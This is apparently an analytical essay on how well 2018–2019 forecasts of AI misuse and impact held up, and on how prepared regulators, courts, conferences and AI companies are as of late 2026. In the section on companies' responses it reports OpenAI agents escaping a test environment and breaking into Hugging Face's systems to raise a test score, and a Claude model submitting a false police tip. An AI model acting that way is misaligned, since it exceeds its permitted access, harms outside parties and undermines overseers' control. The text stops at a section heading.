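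They gave 19 kinds of attack as examples, without probabilities, and warned that some might not be possible within five years. We can check which attacks happened, but we can't calculate a Brier score without probabilities. The outcomes in the table come from four sources. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to December 2025. *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* (iTnews) covers American crime figures for 2025, and *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) covers warnings from late 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the findings of AI100, an expert panel that reports every five years.

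| Expected in 2018 | Record to 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised scams on a large scale | $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 | Came |
| Automated search for software flaws | An AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software in one competition | Came |
| Automated hacking | Worldwide campaigns with little human involvement since at least August 2026 | Came, but later than five years |
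| Convincing fake video and audio | Recordings no longer count as trustworthy in themselves, according to AI100 | Came |
| Mass personalised disinformation | Documented but not widespread | Weaker than feared so far |
| Terrorist attacks with autonomous robots or drones | AI has transformed active military conflicts, which is a different effect | Not shown |
| Automated state surveillance | Already in use in 2018 | Hard to score |

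The FBI's crime report for 2025 was the first in 25 years to include a section on AI. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that involved AI, out of more than a million, and they accounted for about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The FBI thinks the true figure may be higher, and victims presumably often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI. But a complaint that mentions AI does not prove that the fraud depended on it.

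The average loss in the AI-related complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This difference doesn't confirm Brundage and colleagues' expectation that attacks using AI would be especially effective, because it could come from the type of fraud involved. Investment scams made up $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses, compared with about 41% of losses overall, and they may cost victims more than other frauds do.

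Automated hacking took longer than experts had expected. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but cited a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected one within 12 months. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 criminal groups and government-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. Then on 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted governments, police and other critical services since at least October. The bureau had already described ARTEX, an automated tool that finds weaknesses in computer systems and helps to exploit them. Skinner notes that the FBI did not identify the attackers or say which American agencies they had targeted, so outsiders can't judge how much damage the campaigns did.

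The authors barely had to forecast fake recordings, because the first "deepfakes", videos in which software swaps one person's face for another's, spread online in late 2017 while they were still writing. They predicted that such fakes would make people less likely to treat a recording as proof, and the AI100 panel concluded in November 2026 that this had happened.

The predictions about propaganda were less accurate. In experiments, AI-written text changes people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text. But Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI for manipulation was not yet widespread, although they thought it might grow. One possible reason for this limited use is that writing was never the most expensive part of a propaganda campaign, which also has to reach people and hold their attention.

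The AI100 panel says that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today. Yet three of the dangers it highlights, in hacking, warfare and faked recordings, appear in the 2018 report. People could foresee the kinds of harm without knowing how fast the technology would improve. But the report listed 19 possible attacks without probabilities, so some were likely to occur, and the list gave governments little help in deciding which to prepare for first.

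### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, a year after the misuse report, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* and said it would not release the full model because it was concerned about misuse. It expected such systems to lead to writing assistants, more capable chatbots, and better translation and speech recognition. It also expected people to use them for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing.

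OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2 in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study the risks of each version before releasing the next. They also hoped the public would use the time to get used to distrusting what they read. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later said the staged release was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

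GPT-2 nearly had the ability that OpenAI feared. In a Cornell University study that OpenAI reported in its six-month update, 72% of people in one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. But the misuse did not follow. OpenAI watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of GPT-2 and a few explicit plans for misuse, but no sign that anyone was writing the software to carry them out, and interest had faded by mid-May.

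Solaiman and colleagues concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought, because GPT-2 still needed a person to check its output and took some programming skill to use. They warned that this would change once somebody built an easy-to-use interface, a threat they considered substantial but hard to date. ChatGPT provided such an interface three years later. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had been a little more specific about timing, saying in The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* that the company was not yet sounding the alarm but might do so after "two or three more years of progress".

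Solaiman and colleagues also expected that more online platforms would have to detect AI writing by recording details such as how long a text took to write. They gave education as an example, and detecting AI writing soon preoccupied teachers. But their report was about disinformation and mentioned education only in brackets, so they may not have foreseen how prominent the problem would become.

The delay probably did little to prevent misuse. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student decided against publishing a copy, but another group released a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Anyone determined to misuse such a model could therefore have done so before November. No such misuse came to light, which suggests that GPT-2 was of little use to criminals, although OpenAI admitted that it could not observe governments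 or sophisticated gangs.

The months of research still produced useful findings about detecting AI text. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. A simpler detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version but only 74% on text from the largest, an early sign that AI text would become harder to spot.

### Four kinds of outcome

Other effects can be sorted by whether people foresaw them and how large they turned out to be.

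| Group | Effect | Expectation | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen and came | Capable chatbots and writing assistants | OpenAI, 2019 | At least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by early 2026 |
| Foreseen and came | Opposition to data centres | State of AI Report | A campaign issue in the United States in 2026 |
| Foreseen and came | Emotional reliance on chatbots | Warnings since the 1970s, but absent from the main lists of AI misuse | Tens of millions of users of companion apps |
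| Foreseen, but late or weak | AI replaces radiologists | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: within five years | Numbers rose |
| Foreseen, but late or weak | Mass job loss | A common warning, seldom with a date | No effect on overall employment by early 2026 |
| Larger than forecast | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by December 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Larger than forecast | Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
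| Little discussed | AI weakens encryption | Encryption listed as a defence in 2018 | Official calls in late 2026 to move to stronger standards |

The data-centre forecast comes from the State of AI Report, an annual publication that ends with predictions for the next year. State of AI Report's *Predictions* gives the forecast only half credit, because it also said the backlash would affect the results of the 2026 elections. Of the report's 69 graded forecasts, *Predictions* counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The report grades its own forecasts, but it publishes every grade.

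### Radiologists and mass job loss

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years deep learning would clearly outperform them. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed. Its figures show that the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, though some of that growth came before Hinton spoke. Researchers still reported a significant shortage in 2025, and the journalist Derek Thompson says that radiologists' wages have risen too.

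Hinton based a conclusion about radiologists' jobs on a forecast of how well AI would read scans. Even a program that read every scan better than a doctor would not have made radiologists unnecessary by 2021. Hospitals would have had to buy it, regulators to approve it and insurers to pay for it, and somebody would have had to take responsibility for its mistakes. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Cheaper scan-reading might even have led doctors to order more scans.

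Bad advice about AI's effects can do more damage than a bad forecast of a benchmark score. Radiologists take many years to train, so if medical schools had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training them, the radiologist shortage of the 2020s would have been worse and slow to fix.

Mass unemployment has not arrived either. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. If AI eventually replaces many workers, the effect should appear first in roughly this group, because employers can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss staff. Other causes can also reduce hiring of young people, so the signs are only suggestive. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet do the whole of any job that existed in 2022, not even a translator's.

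Few forecasters had predicted mass unemployment by 2026. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave full automation a 50% chance by 2138. Most warnings of mass job loss could therefore still come true, whereas Hinton's forecast had not come true by the date he gave.

### Revenue, adoption and the wider economy

People's willingness to pay for AI surprised forecasters more than anything else about its economic effects. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and that the total had already reached $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales extended over a year, so the companies had not earned $100 billion in the previous 12 months.

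*AI 2027* underestimated AI companies' revenue, even though it expected AI in general to advance faster than it did. In its scenario, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may have been too high.

Adoption also exceeded the forecasts. Most forecasters thought that people would use AI for 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but they used it for 5.7%, over 40% more than expected. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, although very unevenly. More than half of the population uses it in some countries, while the share is probably still below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

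Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In October 2026 Todd judged that they had been right, although he gave no statistics. Revenue has grown rapidly without visibly changing the economy because it is still small by comparison. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in revenue would be only about 0.3% of that even if every customer were American.

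Estimates based on AI use at work give a similar answer. If AI saves a fifth of the time on the 5.7% of tasks where people use it, it saves 1.1% of working time overall. Over the three years after ChatGPT appeared, that is less than 0.4% a year, too little to stand out from the economy's ordinary fluctuations. The saving would not raise output if workers spent the time resting or correcting the AI's mistakes.

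The forecasters seem to have been right that AI's use at work would not yet change the economy much, but companies' spending on building it already affects the economy. The AI100 panel found that investment in data centres and other AI infrastructure is already propping up parts of the American economy, straining supplies of energy and fresh water, and raising fears of a financial bubble. This spending counts towards GDP whether or not the technology makes anyone more productive.

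### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Both early documents dealt mainly with deliberate harm. Any harm to someone who grows attached to a chatbot comes from a legal product that they chose to use. Brundage and colleagues did write that fraudsters might use convincing chatbots to win people's trust through long conversations. They did not discuss dependence, but that is little evidence of whether they foresaw it, because they had excluded unintended harm from the start. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement listed more capable chatbots only as a benefit.

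The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had warned of this danger decades earlier. In the mid-1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. In a 1976 book, he warned that even brief contact with such a simple program could produce delusional thinking in normal people.

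Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, now have tens of millions of users. Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of them show signs of increased loneliness and spend less time with other people. The apps may not be the cause, since lonely people may be more likely to download them.

In 2026 American states took such concerns to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. No court has yet upheld these allegations, and OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

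People had foreseen some of these harms better than others. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned in 2019 that a medical question-answering system somebody had built on GPT-2 was only a proof of concept, and that a system's biases matter especially in medicine. Weizenbaum's warning is close to the allegation about delusions, though he seems to have meant mainly users' belief that the program understood them. Neither Brundage and colleagues nor OpenAI's announcement listed the danger of a chatbot encouraging suicide.

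Some people therefore did foresee emotional reliance. Those who studied how humans respond to computers had described it decades earlier, but the best-known lists of AI's dangers from around 2018 focused on attackers. Nobody involved in either document estimated how many people would form such attachments, so there is no forecast to compare with the tens of millions.

The threat to encryption is a better example of an effect that received little attention. Brundage and colleagues recommended encryption as a general defence against spying and theft. Skinner reports that by December 2026 the head of Cloudflare, an internet company, was warning that advances in AI could threaten existing encryption standards. American security agencies replied that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged organisations to adopt stronger standards sooner.

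### Is AI a normal technology?

If AI's effects usually arrive well after its abilities, society has time to prepare for them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They mean the title as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent.

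They divide the spread of a technology into stages, each with its own delays. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Researchers first develop a method, such as language models. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users make simple apps with it. Finally, habits and organisations adapt, perhaps until everybody has software made for their own needs. Tests of a model's abilities measure progress in the first stage but do not show whether products based on the model are useful.

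They argue that if change is gradual, governments can learn from experience, reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turned out to be normal. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that their case does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

Rapid progress on benchmarks does not by itself refute this view. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some disappointed users took it as support for Narayanan and Kapoor. The two replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these users might not have understood the thesis, which does not depend on whether one model is impressive. By the same reasoning, the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 don't count against it unless they change life outside mathematics. Evidence about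 adoption is more relevant, but mixed. The radiologists and the employment figures fit their account well. Revenue and use at work grew faster than forecasters expected, but still affect only a small part of the economy.

The argument is much weaker for crime. A hospital that wants to use AI needs approval, training and insurance, while a hacker needs none of them. Brundage and colleagues had noted that other researchers often reproduced new AI algorithms within days or weeks. A slow-moving economy therefore gives workers time to adapt but little protection against attackers, and it may even help attackers if their targets are slow to improve their defences.

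*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, attacks the logic of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Its author accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, because a process can start slowly and then speed up. In the original version, the author even concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. The disagreement is about whether AI will eventually change human life more than any technology before it.

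A stronger reply is that AI systems might speed up their own adoption. People took decades to redesign factories around electric motors, which could not do that work themselves. AI systems can already write software, and if they learn to improve themselves and to fit themselves into organisations, the later stages might no longer have to wait for people. AI companies can also use a new model before the public has heard of it, so the delays that hold back hospitals and law firms hardly apply to AI research. The best evidence for this reply is METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI. But the finding concerns one company's work on models, and does not show that other organisations have begun to change faster.

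In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk on 9 July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework was correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and that he was not losing sleep over self-improving AI. He thus conceded that the framework would fail if AI began to improve in a sudden, self-sustaining way, so the two sides now disagree mainly about how likely that is. Narayanan spoke four months before METR published its assessment and two months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

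The share of work done with AI's help would be a fairer test than new benchmark records. Todd forecasts 12% by 2027, about twice the figure for the end of 2025. Steady growth at that rate would be fast but still compatible with a normal technology. If the share rose to half of all work within a few years, or if employment fell sharply across many occupations, the claim that the later stages are slow would be hard to defend.

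### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem in every attempt to guide a new technology. A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody can yet see which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are visible, people and companies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

GPT-2 illustrates the first half of the dilemma. In February 2019 OpenAI had nearly complete control over the model and almost no evidence about its effects. It took precautions against fake news written with the model, which did not materialise at the time, while people's attachment to chatbots received no attention. Hinton's advice about radiologists shows the harm that can come from acting on a wrong early forecast.

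Control can also disappear long before a technology is entrenched. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot recall it, even if few people depend on it yet.

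Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues emphasise this harm, whereas Collingridge's concern about waiting was that the technology becomes harder to change. Faster progress makes both dilemmas worse because it shortens the period in which a technology is still easy to change, while evidence takes as long to collect as before.

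Collingridge recommended making decisions that can easily be reversed if they prove mistaken, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Hosted AI models fit this advice better than downloadable ones because a company can change or withdraw a hosted model for every user at once. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had suggested studying this kind of central access as a way to let people use a system without handing it over.

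A company with technical control over its models still has strong reasons not to withdraw them if they earn it billions of dollars a month. Customers who have reorganised their work around the models also have strong reasons to oppose withdrawal, and people who rely on a chatbot for companionship may resist even changes meant to protect them.

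## Whether institutions are ready

Reversible decisions help only if somebody makes them in time. An institution's ability to do this is separate from its foresight, because it may respond well after AI surprises it or be unable to act on a problem it expected.

An institution is ready if it knows what current AI systems can do, has the legal power to act, has the staff and tools to use that power, and acts within the time available. Outsiders can check each of these, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A regulator with excellent engineers but no legal power can only publish advice, and a court that takes five years to rule may be ruling on a system no longer in use. The time available varies, since slow adoption may give a labour ministry years to prepare, while attackers can use a new model within weeks.

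### What experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported in its summary of 30 July 2026 that only 5% of some 350 foreign policy experts expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI. It also reported that over 70% considered a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change.

The questions were narrower than this summary suggests. In CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, experts judged how well institutions in different countries will have kept pace by 2035, not how well they are doing now. One of the five possible answers was neutral, so the other 95% includes neutral answers as well as pessimistic ones. Respondents also rated how much each of seven events would change their expectations if it happened within three years. More than 70% thought a serious accident would make international governance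 more coherent, but they were not asked whether an accident was more likely to bring change than another event, such as an election.

Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that CFR emailed the survey to its own members and those of partner institutes, and received 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section. If about that many people answered the question on institutions, the 5% amounts to about a dozen. Of those who gave demographic details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 39% considered themselves familiar with technical developments in AI, compared with 73% for international relations, so their views on treaties probably deserve more weight than their views on regulators. More than 80% expected international governance of AI to be fragmented in 2035.

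The AI100 panel of 12 experts reported in November 2026. According to Smith, the panel found that AI governance is fragmented, that governments increasingly treat AI as a national security issue, and that the public has had little say in how companies develop it. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) notes the panel's warning that its findings would already be outdated when people read them. With a doubling time of seven months, AI time horizons grow about 380-fold in the five years between reports.

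AI researchers also seem uneasy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable models). This figure combines people who want a short delay with people who want a ban. As with the AI Impacts surveys, it also depends on who was invited and who chose to answer.

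In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) gave a more specific warning in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the group thinks society is not ready for one. Its members include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers might lose business if governments took the warning seriously.

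Even so, opinions like these are weak evidence of how ready institutions are. "Keeping pace" has no agreed meaning, so nobody can check whether the answers are right. The word "institutions" also covers parliaments, courts and university departments, which may differ greatly. Researchers who favour a slowdown are stating a preference, and may know little about how many engineers a regulator employs. Many of the experts have also read about the same few incidents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The actions of particular institutions are better evidence.

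### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, less than a year after GPT-3 was released. The draft classified AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit.

This approach left a gap because a language model has no single intended use. The same model can sort job applications and write poems, and the draft had no chapter on the companies that make such models. The Council, which represents the member states, added general-purpose AI to its version in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. The European Parliament added its own requirements in June 2023, and the two agreed on a final text in December 2023.

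The table compares the Act's timetable with the growth of AI time horizons, assuming they double every seven months throughout.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 | about 50-fold |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 45 | about 90-fold |
| Requirements for makers of general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 | about 160-fold |
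| The Commission can fine those makers | August 2026 | 63 | about 530-fold |
| High-risk rules apply to uses such as hiring and credit | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 | about 2,600-fold |
| High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, such as lifts | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 | about 5,700-fold |

The Commission proposed the two postponements in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. The Parliament and the member states backed the new dates in 2026. Over the 16-month delay for hiring and credit, time horizons would grow about fivefold if they doubled every seven months, and about 22-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest estimate.

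These comparisons exaggerate the problem for some rules. Longer time horizons don't make a ban on social scoring obsolete, and job applicants need fair decisions however capable the software is. The speed of AI progress matters more for the rules on general-purpose models, which began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's launch made the gap obvious. If time horizons doubled every seven months, they grew about 24-fold over that period.

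Critics argue that rules written early fit badly, and the Act partly supports their case. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so must meet extra safety requirements, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Very few models exceeded this threshold when negotiators agreed on it in 2023. The largest training runs have since passed 10^26, so the threshold now covers models well behind the leaders. As methods improve, it can also miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result two- to sixfold a year, then after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with between a quarter and a thirty-sixth of the compute, and so avoid the extra requirements. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, which limits both problems.

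A faster process would not necessarily have produced a better AI Act. If the EU had adopted the 2021 draft within a year, the law would have had no chapter on general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers would have had to amend it while companies were already preparing to follow it. Because they were still negotiating, they could add the chapter to the draft instead.

The EU now has strong legal powers over AI, but weaker staff and tools for using them. The Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine the companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the standards are late, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities that are to enforce the Act. Many other governments are at an earlier stage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that national AI strategies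 are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. A strategy alone does not give a government inspectors or the power to fine anyone.

### The United States

The United States has no comparable federal law, and for much of 2026 the White House argued against slowing AI down. In September, President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). In October he set up a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. But in November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

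Congress did not fill the gap. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it has not become law. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

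The inaction comes despite public concern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view in October, and that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Hendrix compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though differences in wording probably explain part of the range. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which makes new laws more likely, but President Trump could still veto them.

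Federal agencies moved faster than Congress because they could use existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has been able to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938. It opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

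An FTC subpoena can obtain information that a voluntary inspection would miss, because a company cannot refuse it as easily. METR saw Anthropic's internal data only with the company's permission, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication. Under consumer law, however, the FTC can punish a company for misleading customers about safety but has no clear power to stop it from training a model that might be dangerous.

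Security agencies have relied on requests, which leave AI companies to decide how far to comply. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. The government had responded quickly, but the companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

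### States, voters and courts

Some American states have legislated much faster than the EU. California's law on frontier AI was introduced in January 2025 and signed less than nine months later. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It is far less ambitious than the AI Act, and the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin. Such votes can keep a data centre out of a county, but they give voters no say over the models that companies train elsewhere.

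Supporters of light regulation argue that existing law covers most harms, because courts can apply old principles to new products. The nine states suing OpenAI did not wait for a federal AI law. Courts also don't have to predict which harms will matter, since the people who suffered them bring the evidence. This is an advantage when forecasts are as unreliable as those about GPT-2.

Courts usually act only after somebody has suffered harm and can show who caused it. That works tolerably for a misleading advertisement, but it would help little after a disaster whose damages no company could afford to pay. Courts must also adapt their own work to AI. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a project that tracks the spread of generative AI in four American state courts. The researchers calibrate their detectors on documented cases of hallucination, in which an AI system invents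 something such as a legal precedent. Judges can penalise lawyers who submit invented precedents under existing law, but somebody still has to check the citations.

### How a scientific conference responded

Universities and scientific societies have felt AI's effects directly, especially in mathematics and computer science. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. The public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665 submissions in November 2026.

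The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A conference normally treats a correct and interesting paper as evidence that its authors understand the subject. If AI can find the proof and write it up, that evidence disappears, even when the proof is right. The committee therefore adopted several experimental rules:

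- Each author may submit at most five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- An author must explain the work in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The video tests understanding more directly than the paper does, although an author could have AI write the script. Publishing names gives authors a reason not to submit work they can't defend. The limit of five papers probably has less effect, since few researchers would have submitted more than that before.

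The rules did not keep submissions down, although the total might have been higher without them. If each paper needs three reviews, 1,665 submissions require about 5,000 reviews, more than twice as many as before, and most reviewers are volunteers. Letting reviewers use AI may be the only practical way to handle the load, but AI is worse at judging research than at producing results that can be checked.

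STOC could act within one yearly cycle because its committee knows the field and can change the conference's rules without anyone else's approval. If the rules fail, next year's committee can drop them. Hiring is harder to change because each university sets its own rules. Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty has made a nonbinding recommendation that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well candidates understand them.

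### The AI companies' own response

AI companies can respond fastest. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, and that AI development might need to slow down to give "enough time for society to harden".

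On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after one of them gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

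These responses were fast, but each followed a failure that the company's safeguards had not prevented. The companies also do not always know what their systems are doing. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

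International bodies have begun to study such failures quickly. By October, *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of frontier AI, had cited a report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI about the Hugging Face incident. The panel, which the United Nations set up in 2025, can inform governments, but it can't order a company to do anything.

### Why companies ask others to slow them down

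A company that pauses by itself may fall behind. If two companies would both rather slow down together than race, each can do better by racing whatever the other does, because it either gains a lead or avoids losing ground. Both therefore race. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, and the usual solution is a rule that binds everyone.

Employees of the leading companies made this argument in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing all the leading developers together, because "the world lacks the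 technical and governance tools" to do so. They do not call for a slowdown.

That is an unusually direct admission that institutions are not ready, from people who know the technology well. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, adds that AI progress keeps surprising her no matter how often she revises her predictions. But signing is easy, because the letter doesn't commit the signatories or their employers to slowing down.

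Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

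A wait of two to three months seems realistic for outside evaluators, since METR's study of Anthropic took about 11 weeks even with the company's cooperation. The wait would slow progress moderately. If a company now starts using a much stronger model every six months, the cycle would lengthen to eight or nine months, and the company would go through a quarter to a third fewer generations of models in a given period. Progress would slow by less than that, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

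In July the AI Futures Project went much further, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world could prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In November critics accused Anthropic of still racing towards self-improving AI, in Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic's position is awkward because it calls for a slowdown while METR estimates that its own progress has roughly doubled in speed. The prisoner's dilemma would explain that behaviour, but a company with no intention of slowing down could also use it as an excuse.

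### The case against stricter rules

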